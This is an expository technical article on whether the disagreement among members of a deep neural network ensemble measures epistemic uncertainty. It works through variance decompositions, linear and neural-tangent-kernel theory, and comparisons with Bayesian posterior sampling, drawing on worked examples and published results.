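# Whether disagreement in deep ensembles measures epistemic uncertainty

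## What ensemble disagreement is and what it is meant to measure

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same task. Each member starts from its own random weights and works through the training data in its own random order, so the members give somewhat different predictions for a new input. The spread of these predictions is the ensemble's disagreement. Engineers and scientists widely report it as the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be removed with suitable data. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric and comes from randomness in the outcome. For example, someone who picks up a bent coin could estimate its bias from a few hundred tosses, which would reduce their epistemic uncertainty, but they still couldn't be sure how the next toss would land.

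It is unclear whether disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Networks can disagree for reasons that have little to do with missing data, and they can all make the same mistake. The question matters in practice because people build systems that act on the measured disagreement.

Ensemble disagreement can help researchers decide which data to collect. Researchers who simulate materials fit networks to energies and forces from quantum-mechanical calculations, which take a lot of computing time. Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin (2026), in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*, describe a common way to run fewer of them. Researchers train three to eight networks, let a simulation propose arrangements of atoms, and run the quantum-mechanical calculation only where the networks disagree. One such ensemble described liquid water, several phases of ice and the surface between water and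 air after only 814 reference calculations. Disagreement can also indicate when a laboratory robot should act cautiously. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) presents a chemistry robot that uses an ensemble of control networks, on the hypothesis that their variance grows along with their error as the robot strays from the demonstrations it learned from. Forecasters want to know which predictions to distrust. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) computes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for forecasts of El Niño, and neither calculation needs the true outcome, so both are available on the day of the forecast. If disagreement measures the wrong thing, the researchers simulating materials waste computing time, and the robot may break something.

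### The recipe

Most current practice goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which proposed an alternative to Bayesian neural networks that needed few changes to ordinary training.

1. Build a network that outputs a probability distribution. A classifier already does this, with one probability per class. A regression network needs two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$.
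2. Train it with a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. The usual cross-entropy loss for classifiers qualifies. For regression the loss on one example is $\tfrac12\log\sigma^2(x) + (y-\mu(x))^2/2\sigma^2(x)$, up to a constant.
3. Draw $M$ separate sets of random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
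4. Train every member on the entire dataset, shuffled afresh for each, with no contact between members.
5. Average the $M$ predicted distributions with equal weights.

The original version also includes adversarial training, which adds copies of the training inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described this step as optional because it helped on some datasets but not others.

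A network that misses a target by a wide margin can reduce its regression loss by predicting a larger variance $\sigma^2(x)$, although this increases the logarithmic term in the loss. This trade-off is supposed to make $\sigma^2(x)$ match the noise level, but $\sigma^2(x)$ can also include the network's own errors.

### Splitting the total in two

For regression, the averaged prediction is a mixture of $M$ bell curves, and its variance separates exactly by the law of total variance:

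$$\text{total} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first sum is the average noise that the members predict, conventionally treated as the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of their means around the common mean $\bar\mu(x)$. This is the disagreement, which is supposed to measure the epistemic part. Suppose five members predict means of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, each with variance 0.04. Their common mean is 1.0, and the squared deviations are 0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.02. The total is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, so a third of the ensemble's uncertainty would count as epistemic.

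Classification needs a different measure of uncertainty, and the usual choice is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m).$$

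Suppose an ensemble has two members and must choose between two classes. If one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats (natural units). Each member's own forecast has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the difference is about 0.368 nats. If both members give the first class 0.5, the average forecast and its entropy are the same as before, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the difference is zero. The average forecast alone therefore cannot show whether the members confidently disagree or agree that the classes are equally likely. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a laboratory that ignores this distinction and buys labels wherever total entropy is high will spend part of its budget on inputs whose outcomes are simply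 noisy.

The measure has its own slant. Members at 0.6 and 0.4 favor different classes, yet they yield only about 0.02 nats, because each is nearly as uncertain as the average. (The original recipe defined disagreement as a sum of divergences between each member and the average. Algebraically that is just $M$ times $I$, or about 0.736 nats for the pair at 0.9 and 0.1.)

### Where the word "epistemic" comes from

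Both formulas have a Bayesian justification, and the ideas behind them predate their use with plain ensembles. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out the formulas for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights $w$. The prior $p(w)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data $D$ under each setting of the weights, which gives the posterior, $p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$. If many different settings fit the data, the posterior stays wide.

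When the weights are drawn from the posterior, the entropy difference above is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. This is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the right weights. It is also the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights from observing the outcome at that input, so a high value is a reason to collect the label.

Depeweg and colleagues tried this on small artificial problems. In one, 750 points lay in three clusters with few points between them, and the noise level varied with the input. The epistemic term was high between the clusters, but total uncertainty did not distinguish those regions. When they used each quantity to choose new data points, the epistemic term led to better predictions on two of three problems and about the same on the third. The accuracy of the split depended on how well their method approximated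 the posterior. Results from one setting of the method agreed with those from a much more exact sampler, but results from other settings did not.

A deep ensemble uses its trained members in place of posterior draws. The calculation is the same, and the result has the same name. Whether it also has the same meaning depends on whether training from random starts produces networks in roughly the proportions that the posterior would. *SAFE-CHEM* treats this as settled, giving it only half a sentence. Gillis and Trappenberg also caution that even the Bayesian split is a modeling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric for one choice of model and input features and as epistemic for another.

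### What makes the members differ

In the standard recipe, all members train on the same examples. They differ in their initialization, which sets the starting weights, and in data order, which determines the small batch of examples used for each update. A neural network's loss has many low points, and these random differences lead members to different ones. The resulting variation is called seed variance because the random seed controls both initialization and data order.

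A statistician would ask for something else: how much would the prediction move if chance had delivered a different training set from the same source? That is data variance. For a prediction $f$ that depends on the dataset $D$ and the seed $s$, the law of total variance applies once more:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_s(f)\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[f]\bigr).$$

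*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) splits epistemic uncertainty into one term for the training procedure and one for the data. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement can only estimate the variance due to random seeds on that dataset. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, conclude that this disagreement omits the data term entirely.

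The bootstrap is the classical way to imitate data variance without new data. It draws $N$ times at random with replacement from a dataset of $N$ examples and trains a model on the result. Each example has probability $1-(1-1/N)^N$ of appearing at least once, which approaches $1 - 1/e$ as $N$ grows, so a resample holds about 63% of the distinct points. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use a gentler form that gives every example a random positive weight and drops none. The original deep ensemble recipe does not use the bootstrap, which hurt performance in the experiments reported with that recipe.

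There is still a decent informal argument that variance across seeds should reflect missing data. Where examples are scarce, many functions fit them equally well, so each member's prediction depends on its starting point. Plentiful examples force all members to nearly the same prediction, wherever they start. How far this argument holds is an empirical and mathematical question.

### Five tests

A measure of missing knowledge ought to behave in certain ways, and each can be put as a question about disagreement:

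1. Does it fall as relevant data is added?
2. Does it rise away from the data?
3. Does it stay put when only the training procedure changes?
4. Is its scale right?
5. Does it track actual error, including error that all members share?

Jain and Bates prove that the mutual information shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ examples, provided that the model is correctly specified and meets standard regularity conditions. Doubling the data should then roughly halve it. The relevance of the added data also matters. Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data from the usual source can leave uncertainty about an unfamiliar input unchanged.

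Distance from the training data is hard to define. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. Disagreement was higher for letters that looked unlike any digit, and lowest for the letter I, which looks like a 1. This ranking is sensible as a judgment of shape, but it is no use to a system that must reject letters. In some ensembles, disagreement barely changes when the inputs shift. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that in ensembles of graph neural networks, which process data made of nodes and links, the members' predictions stayed close together under such a shift even as their errors grew.

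The test on training procedure relies on the fact that training for longer adds no information to the dataset. In Young's example, a hidden coin decides whether the probability of an outcome is 0.9 or 0.1, and the available data carry no information about the coin. The correct mutual information is therefore 0.368 nats, as in the worked example above. For ensembles of eight small networks, the measured value was 0.231 after very brief training and 0.00035 with a training budget 3,000 times larger. By then every member had converged on 0.5, the best single forecast without seeing the coin, so the members barely disagreed. Young's networks learned from many fresh draws of the whole problem rather than one fixed dataset, so the same collapse may not occur in ordinary ensembles.

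One could also object to the test itself. *DEUP* (Lahlou et al., 2021) observes that the training procedure helps determine which functions a network can represent in practice. On that view, a new procedure amounts to a new model, whose uncertainty may legitimately differ. The test is most informative when a change such as a larger initial weight scale alters the disagreement but not the accuracy.

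Some uses of ensemble disagreement require its values to be the right size, while others mainly require it to rank inputs correctly. A chemist who picks the hundred configurations with the most disagreement would pick the same ones if every value doubled, but a robot that stops above a fixed threshold needs the right size. The size is hard to check because the true epistemic uncertainty is unknown for real datasets. Jiménez and colleagues therefore use an artificial problem where they can draw new data at will. They train 10 networks on each of 20 datasets and use the variance across all 200 networks as a reference. The disagreement of a ten-member deep ensemble was lower than this reference. The reference covers only variance, so it would not reveal an error that all 200 networks make in the same direction.

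That leaves error. A little algebra shows what disagreement can and cannot reveal about it. For any true value $t$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m - t)^2 = (\bar\mu - t)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

Disagreement is the average squared error of the members minus the squared error of their mean, which is the amount that averaging reduces the error. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* notes the same identity for class probabilities. In the earlier example of five members centered on 1.0, disagreement is 0.02 whether the truth is 1.0 or 3.0, but the ensemble's squared error is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

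Any link between disagreement and the ensemble's error therefore has to be established empirically, and the results vary. In a network that predicts the physical results of a robot's actions, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and error for one-step predictions in familiar situations. Chepkasov and colleagues find the correlation weak and unreliable in several recent comparisons of models for atomic forces. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow spreads even when their common prediction is wrong. This happens in an artificial problem from Jiménez and colleagues. In one region, the curve wiggles sharply with almost no noise, and all members smooth over the wiggles in the same way. Their disagreement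 stays low while the predicted noise variance rises to account for the misfit, so epistemic uncertainty is counted as aleatoric.

Some definitions of epistemic uncertainty don't require disagreement to detect errors that all ensemble members share. Kato and colleagues (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, found that some authors count model misspecification as part of epistemic uncertainty and others leave it out of the discussion. Lahlou and colleagues want it counted, and criticize measures based on spread for missing it. An exact Bayesian posterior over the weights of a misspecified model would miss it too. An ensemble that fails to detect shared error may therefore still accurately measure uncertainty about the weights, but agreement among its members doesn't show that the prediction is safe.

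## Exact results for linear and very wide networks

For most networks, measuring an ensemble's disagreement requires training the ensemble. For linear models and extremely wide networks, there are formulas for both the disagreement and the exact Bayesian variance given the same data, so the two can be compared term by term.

### Losses with a single solution

A strictly convex loss has a single minimum. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting weights, so every ensemble member ends with the same weights and disagreement is zero. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, prove this for linear regression when the members differ only in their starting weights.

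Suppose we want to estimate an unknown number $\theta$ from noisy measurements $y_i$. The prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement has noise of variance 1. After $n$ measurements the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 after one measurement and 0.1 after nine. Each member of an ensemble would minimize $\tfrac12\sum_i(\theta-y_i)^2+\tfrac12\theta^2$, where the last term comes from the prior. Every member converges to the same estimate, the sum of the measurements divided by $n+1$, so their disagreement is zero for every $n$, including $n=0$, when every estimate is 0.

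Dwaracherla and colleagues regard this as a failed sanity check, but they concede that the example may be a bit contrived because many deep learning losses are not convex. In their classification experiments, an ordinary ensemble of neural networks did better than a single network. The proof still matters for deep networks because it shows that missing data produces disagreement only if the loss allows several solutions.

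### Linear models with more weights than data

Young derives the ensemble disagreement for a linear model $f(x)=x^\top w$ with $d$ weights, trained on $n<d$ noiseless examples. The rows of a matrix $X$ hold the training inputs, $y$ holds the labels, and training minimizes $\tfrac12\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2$. Each starting weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$.

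The gradient of this loss is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, a weighted sum of the training inputs. Each training step therefore moves the weights along directions that the training inputs span, and never at right angles to them. Let $P_N$ be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to every training input. That part of the weights stays at its starting value, while the rest moves until the model fits the data exactly:

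$$w_\infty = P_N w_0 + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y .$$

The second term is the same for all members. The first is random with covariance $\alpha^2P_N$, so the members' predictions at a query $x_\star$ have variance

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(x_\star)\bigr)=\alpha^2\lVert P_Nx_\star\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the true weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Noiseless data determine the component of the weights in the span of the training inputs and leave the orthogonal component at its prior variance. The Bayesian posterior variance at the query is therefore $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx_\star\rVert^2$.

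For example, suppose a model has two weights and one training example, the input $(1,0)$ with label 2. Training moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at its initial value. At the query $(0,1)$, the prediction is the second weight. If $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, the disagreement is 0.01 and the posterior variance is 1, so the ensemble's standard deviation is a tenth of the correct one. With $\alpha=10$, the same data would give a disagreement of 100.

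Young checked the formula by simulation, with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members per ensemble, at eleven values of $\alpha$ from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance matched the formula with a median relative error of 1.9%. This is about as small as sampling noise allows, since a variance estimated from 256 draws is typically off by about 9%, or 3% after averaging ten repeats. The ensemble's variance matched the Bayesian variance only where $\alpha$ equaled $\tau$.

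Young concludes that disagreement tracks the optimization procedure and not the epistemic term. This is right about the scale of disagreement, because the starting scale $\alpha$ is a training choice. Changing it doesn't change the average prediction of a large ensemble, so disagreement changes while accuracy and the data stay the same. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls all weights toward zero, has a similar effect. With a decay strength of 0.01, the first weight in the example would settle at 1.98 instead of 2, but the second would shrink steadily. Its variance would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0014 by training time 100 and eventually to zero, because the penalty makes the loss strictly convex.

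The conclusion applies only to the scale of the ensemble variance. Both variances are proportional to $\lVert P_Nx_\star\rVert^2$, so the ensemble ranks all inputs exactly as the posterior does. A second example at $(2,0)$ would leave both variances at $(0,1)$ unchanged, and an example at $(0,1)$ would bring both to zero. The ranking is enough for choosing which data to collect, and anyone who knew $\tau$ could correct the scale by multiplying every ensemble variance by one constant.

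This defense depends on two of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the prior is isotropic, so it treats all weight directions alike. Suppose a model has three weights, the data determine only the first, and the other two have prior variances of 1 and 0.01. The posterior variance is then 1 at the query $(0,1,0)$ and 0.04 at $(0,0,2)$. An ensemble whose weights all start at the same scale $\alpha$ gives variances of $\alpha^2$ and $4\alpha^2$, which ranks the two queries in the wrong order. A change of units can also matter, because recording a feature in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the disagreement along that feature by a million.

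The other assumption is that the labels contain no noise. If an engineer measures one direction once and another nine times, with the same noise and prior variances as in the earlier example, the posterior variances are 0.5 and 0.1. The ensemble's variance is zero in both directions, because its members agree wherever the data determine a best fit, no matter how noisy that fit is.

### The neural tangent kernel

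A neural network is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one behaves almost as if it were. For small changes from the starting weights $\theta_0$,

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)$ lists how sensitive the prediction at $x$ is to each weight. If it stays fixed during training, it plays the same part as the input vector of a linear model, with one entry for every weight in the network. The dot product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018:

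$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0).$$

It measures how far a training step on the example $x'$ moves the prediction at $x$.

Width keeps the gradient nearly fixed because tiny changes to many weights can together change the output substantially. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that with squared loss and a small enough learning rate, the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel also becomes the same for every random seed.

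The members of an infinitely wide ensemble still differ in the functions $f_0$ that they compute before training. These functions follow a Gaussian process, meaning that the outputs at any set of inputs have a joint bell-curve distribution. Their covariance is another kernel, $K(x,x')$. If $X$ now stands for the set of training inputs and $Y$ for their labels, a fully trained member computes

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+q(x)\bigl(Y-f_0(X)\bigr),\qquad q(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

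Each member thus starts from a random function, and training corrects its errors at the training inputs. The coefficients $q(x)$ determine how much of each correction reaches another input $x$. The disagreement follows directly:

$$V(x)=K(x,x)-2\,q(x)K(X,x)+q(x)K(X,X)q(x)^\top .$$

Exact Bayesian inference with the same distribution of random functions as its prior, and noiseless data, would give

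$$V_{\text{Bayes}}(x)=K(x,x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x).$$

The two agree if $q(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}$, which holds whenever $K$ and $\Theta$ are proportional. They are proportional in the linear model above, where $\Theta(x,x')=x^\top x'$ and $K(x,x')=\alpha^2x^\top x'$. They are not proportional in an ordinary network, because $K$ accounts only for the final layer's share of $\Theta$ and the earlier layers contribute the rest. Gradient descent therefore spreads corrections according to $\Theta$, a different kernel from the $K$ that describes how the random functions vary. Lee and colleagues conclude that the trained networks are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model, except when only the final layer learns or when the network has an identity activation function and no bias terms.

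He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that the disagreement is always at least the exact posterior variance with prior $K$ and at most the exact posterior variance with prior $\Theta$. The lower bound holds because the Bayesian coefficients are the values of $q(x)$ that minimize $V(x)$.

A network with one hidden layer shows the size of the gap. Let

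$$f(x)=\sqrt{2/h}\,\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\max(0,w_i^\top x),$$

with standard normal starting weights and inputs of length 1, and let the number of hidden units $h$ grow without limit. For two inputs at an angle $\varphi$, the kernels are

$$K=\frac{\sin\varphi+(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi},\qquad \Theta=K+\frac{(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\pi}.$$

After training on a single example, the formulas give these variances:

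| Angle between query and example | Posterior with prior $K$ | Ensemble disagreement | Posterior with prior $\Theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.716 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |

Disagreement rises with distance from the example, as it should, and stays within 3% of the posterior uncertainty with prior $K$. With prior $\Theta$, the ratio of disagreement to posterior uncertainty varies from 0.32 to 0.47, so no single constant would correct the disagreement. The fair comparison depends on which prior better describes the problem. He et al. prefer $\Theta$, and recover the corresponding posterior by adding a suitable fixed random function to each member.

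In one very easy case, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples, then tested them on inputs along the line between two of the examples. The mean and spread of the ensemble's predictions followed the tangent-kernel formula throughout training. At the end, they were similar to the exact Bayesian prediction with prior $K$, but still noticeably different.

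Their formula also covers training that stops early. On the training inputs, disagreement along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ after training for time $t$ at learning rate $\eta$. Disagreement along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues can persist for a long time, so the stopping time affects how much the members disagree.

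None of these variances depends on the labels. Members of an infinitely wide ensemble disagree by the same amount whether the labels follow a smooth curve or vary erratically, and the posterior variance of a Bayesian model with a fixed kernel is also the same in both cases. Neither variance can therefore be used to detect a kernel that suits the problem badly.

### Which randomness remains

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, use the same theory to separate the sources of variation. They assume a sufficiently wide network trained to convergence on the whole dataset at once, in infinitesimally small steps. Under these assumptions, the order of the examples and the stopping time have no effect, so initialization is the only training randomness left. Ordinary training uses small random batches, so the result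 cannot show that data order is unimportant in practice.

Their loss includes a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, which replaces the exact fit above with a smoothed one. For the average prediction of an $M$-member ensemble, the earlier split into data variance and seed variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar f_M)=\operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[f]\bigr)+\frac1M\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_s(f)\bigr].$$

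Adding members therefore reduces the seed variance but not the data variance. Disagreement does not include the data variance, so in the example with noisy measurements it could be zero at inputs where a different set of measurements would have changed the prediction.

In this setting, one can remove the seed variance without training a large ensemble. Huang and colleagues train a second network from the same starting weights as the first, but with every label set to zero (the average output of an untrained network). Without the smoothing, the second network's output after training is $f_0(x)-q(x)f_0(X)$, which is exactly the difference between the first network's output and the average of an infinite ensemble. Subtracting it from the first network's output gives that average.

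Disagreement can represent missing knowledge even if a computation can remove it without new data. The same subtraction works in the linear model, where disagreement is proportional to the posterior variance. It turns one random prediction into the average prediction, much as one could replace a posterior sample with the posterior mean, and the Bayesian uncertainty around that mean remains. Removing the disagreement this way therefore doesn't show whether the original spread was informative.

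### How practical networks depart from the theory

The formulas above assume infinite width, squared loss and features that do not change during training, but classification needs a different loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the approach to classifiers trained with a penalty on their weights. It finds that each trained member corresponds to the most probable function under a prior with a different mean. The members' spread still differs from Bayesian uncertainty.

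At finite width, the kernel varies between seeds. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) measures this variation in networks that physicists use to describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. Across 100 networks, the overall size of the kernel at initialization varied less as the hidden layers became wider, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation grew with the number of training examples, so larger datasets need wider networks. The approximation still described the training of a residual network with 1,024 channels on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

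Variation in the kernel adds to the disagreement and can change its pattern. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separate the noise in a network's initial function from the noise in its kernel. The terms involving kernel noise shrink in inverse proportion to the width. In a small artificial problem, the variance from the initial function followed the distance to the data, while the variance from the kernel followed the angle.

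They then removed the initial-function noise from real ensembles by subtracting each member's untrained output. They trained ten convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and scored how well the variance separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has a higher variance than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the noise raised the score for photographs of house numbers from 0.516 to 0.562, but lowered it for photographs of scenes from 0.789 to 0.691. Test accuracy fell from 39.7% to 37.5%. The two ensembles ranked images differently despite having the same training data and similar accuracy, which is evidence against the defense that only the scale of disagreement depends on training choices. However, these networks were small and not very accurate.

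Theory also gives reason to doubt that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study models that train only a final layer on random, fixed features. The number of features (the width) exceeds the number of training examples. They prove under mild conditions that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model of infinite width. Disagreement is therefore the expected squared change in a member's prediction if its width became infinite.

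If the features are Gaussian, the variance for $N$ examples and $D$ features is the Gaussian-process posterior variance times a constant proportional to $1/(D-N-1)$. Disagreement again ranks inputs correctly, but its scale depends on the width. With six examples, going from 200 to 400 features raises the divisor from 193 to 393, which roughly halves the disagreement without any new data. The proportionality fails for more realistic features. In a test with six examples and 200 features of the $\max(0,\cdot)$ type, the disagreement and the posterior variance differed substantially across the range of inputs. Dern and colleagues conclude that disagreement measures the effect of extra capacity and not any conventional kind of uncertainty. The first claim is a theorem for their models, but the second depends on the features, because with Gaussian features the disagreement is also proportional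 to the posterior variance, a conventional measure of uncertainty.

Practical networks depart most from the tangent-kernel theory by learning features, meaning that their hidden layers change to suit the task. Critics call the tangent-kernel limit "lazy" because individual weights barely move. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly defends the limit, arguing that tiny changes in many neurons can add up to a large change in the output. But it accepts that with one hidden layer, the features in this limit stay random and fixed.

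Another way of scaling a network lets its features change at any width. It shrinks the untrained output as the network grows, much like reducing $\alpha$ in the linear model. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, show that the variance across initializations is then inversely proportional to the width, to leading order. In the infinite-width limit, all members would make the same predictions, even at inputs far from any data, whereas in the tangent-kernel limit they would still disagree, given the same architecture and examples.

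Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested networks with this second scaling. When they trained on a fixed set of 200,000 images, the amount that seed variance contributed to the test error tended to zero as the networks became wider. The width needed to reproduce the infinite limit depends on the task. A width of 128 was nearly enough on a simple image task with five million examples, each seen only once in training. Language models trained on a collection of Wikipedia articles needed widths of around 4,000.

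## Whether an ensemble approximates a Bayesian posterior

Researchers cannot compute the posterior exactly for a network of ordinary size, so they approximate it. Some regard a deep ensemble as one of the better approximations. If they are right, disagreement in the ensemble roughly measures what it does in the Bayesian formulas, and calling it "epistemic" is justified to the extent that the term is justified for the posterior.

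### Averaging over several modes

A Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all possible weights $w$ in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw .$$

A deep network's posterior has many peaks, called modes. Each mode lies in a basin, the region of weights from which training leads to the same low point of the loss. Popular Bayesian approximations fit a bell curve around one mode and draw networks from it. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that most of these draws are redundant, because networks from the same basin make similar predictions. Separate training runs tend to end in different basins, so each new ensemble member adds more to the averaged prediction.

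One test of this used a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for nearly exact sampling from the posterior. Between the clusters of data, an ensemble of 50 networks was about as uncertain as those samples, while a Gaussian approximation to the posterior was far too confident. Adding networks to the ensemble quickly brought it closer to the nearly exact result, but drawing more samples from the Gaussian made almost no difference.

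Wilson and Izmailov argue that the members of a deep ensemble should converge along with the Bayesian posterior as data accumulate, because they all have the same architecture and loss. They are responding to the objection that ensembles work by combining several models into a richer one, whereas a Bayesian average assumes that a single setting of the weights is correct and narrows toward it. They accept that some ensembles combine models this way, but say that deep ensembles do not.

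This is an argument about the average prediction. Wilson and Izmailov state that an accurate average doesn't require posterior samples "or even a faithful approximation to the posterior." But a good average doesn't guarantee that the disagreement between members is also right, as the two-member ensembles in the first section showed.

An ensemble's accuracy also doesn't show that it is Bayesian. If three classifiers each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote errs 10.4% of the time, whatever distribution they came from. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, argue that posterior samples are poorly suited to cancelling errors this way. Under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on one model as data accumulate, so its samples increasingly make the same mistakes. On four classification datasets, elaborate Bayesian ensembles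 from earlier work were no more accurate than plain ones.

### Comparison with long sampling runs

The most direct test so far compares an ensemble with actual posterior samples from a modern network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can produce these samples, but it takes a great deal of computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface that is lower where posterior probability is higher. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the steps. In the long run, the accepted points follow the posterior distribution.

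Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran this algorithm on 512 of Google's TPU chips, using a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a full pass through the training set. They ran three separate chains, discarding the first 50 samples from each and keeping the next 240, for a total of 720. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

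They then compared the averaged predictions of cheaper methods with those of the reference. Agreement is the share of test images on which both methods give the same class the highest probability. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images, so identical predictions score 0. They also tested on images corrupted by, for example, blur or noise. The first row of the table compares one chain with the other two, which indicates how closely any method can be expected to match the reference.

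| Method | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Bell curve around one mode | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Noisy gradient sampling, basic | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
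| Noisy gradient sampling, best variant | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |

On ordinary test images, the ensemble closes about 70% of the gap in agreement between a single network and the separate chain. It also beats the bell-curve method, which most researchers classify as Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues say it beats basic noisy gradient sampling on total variation too, but they report a slightly worse score for the ensemble (0.115) than for the sampling method (0.110).

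On corrupted images, the ensemble closes only about half of the gap in agreement. The match is therefore worse on unfamiliar inputs, where people most want a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

These scores have the same limitation as the argument about averages, because they compare mean predictions and not the spread of the members. Some indirect evidence suggests that this spread differs from the posterior's. The ensemble's averaged predictions were more confident than the reference, so its total uncertainty was lower, but this doesn't show whether the epistemic or the aleatoric part was too small. For some test images, some posterior samples gave the correct label a probability near 1 and others near 0. The members of an ensemble that matched the posterior would have to disagree almost as much as possible on those images.

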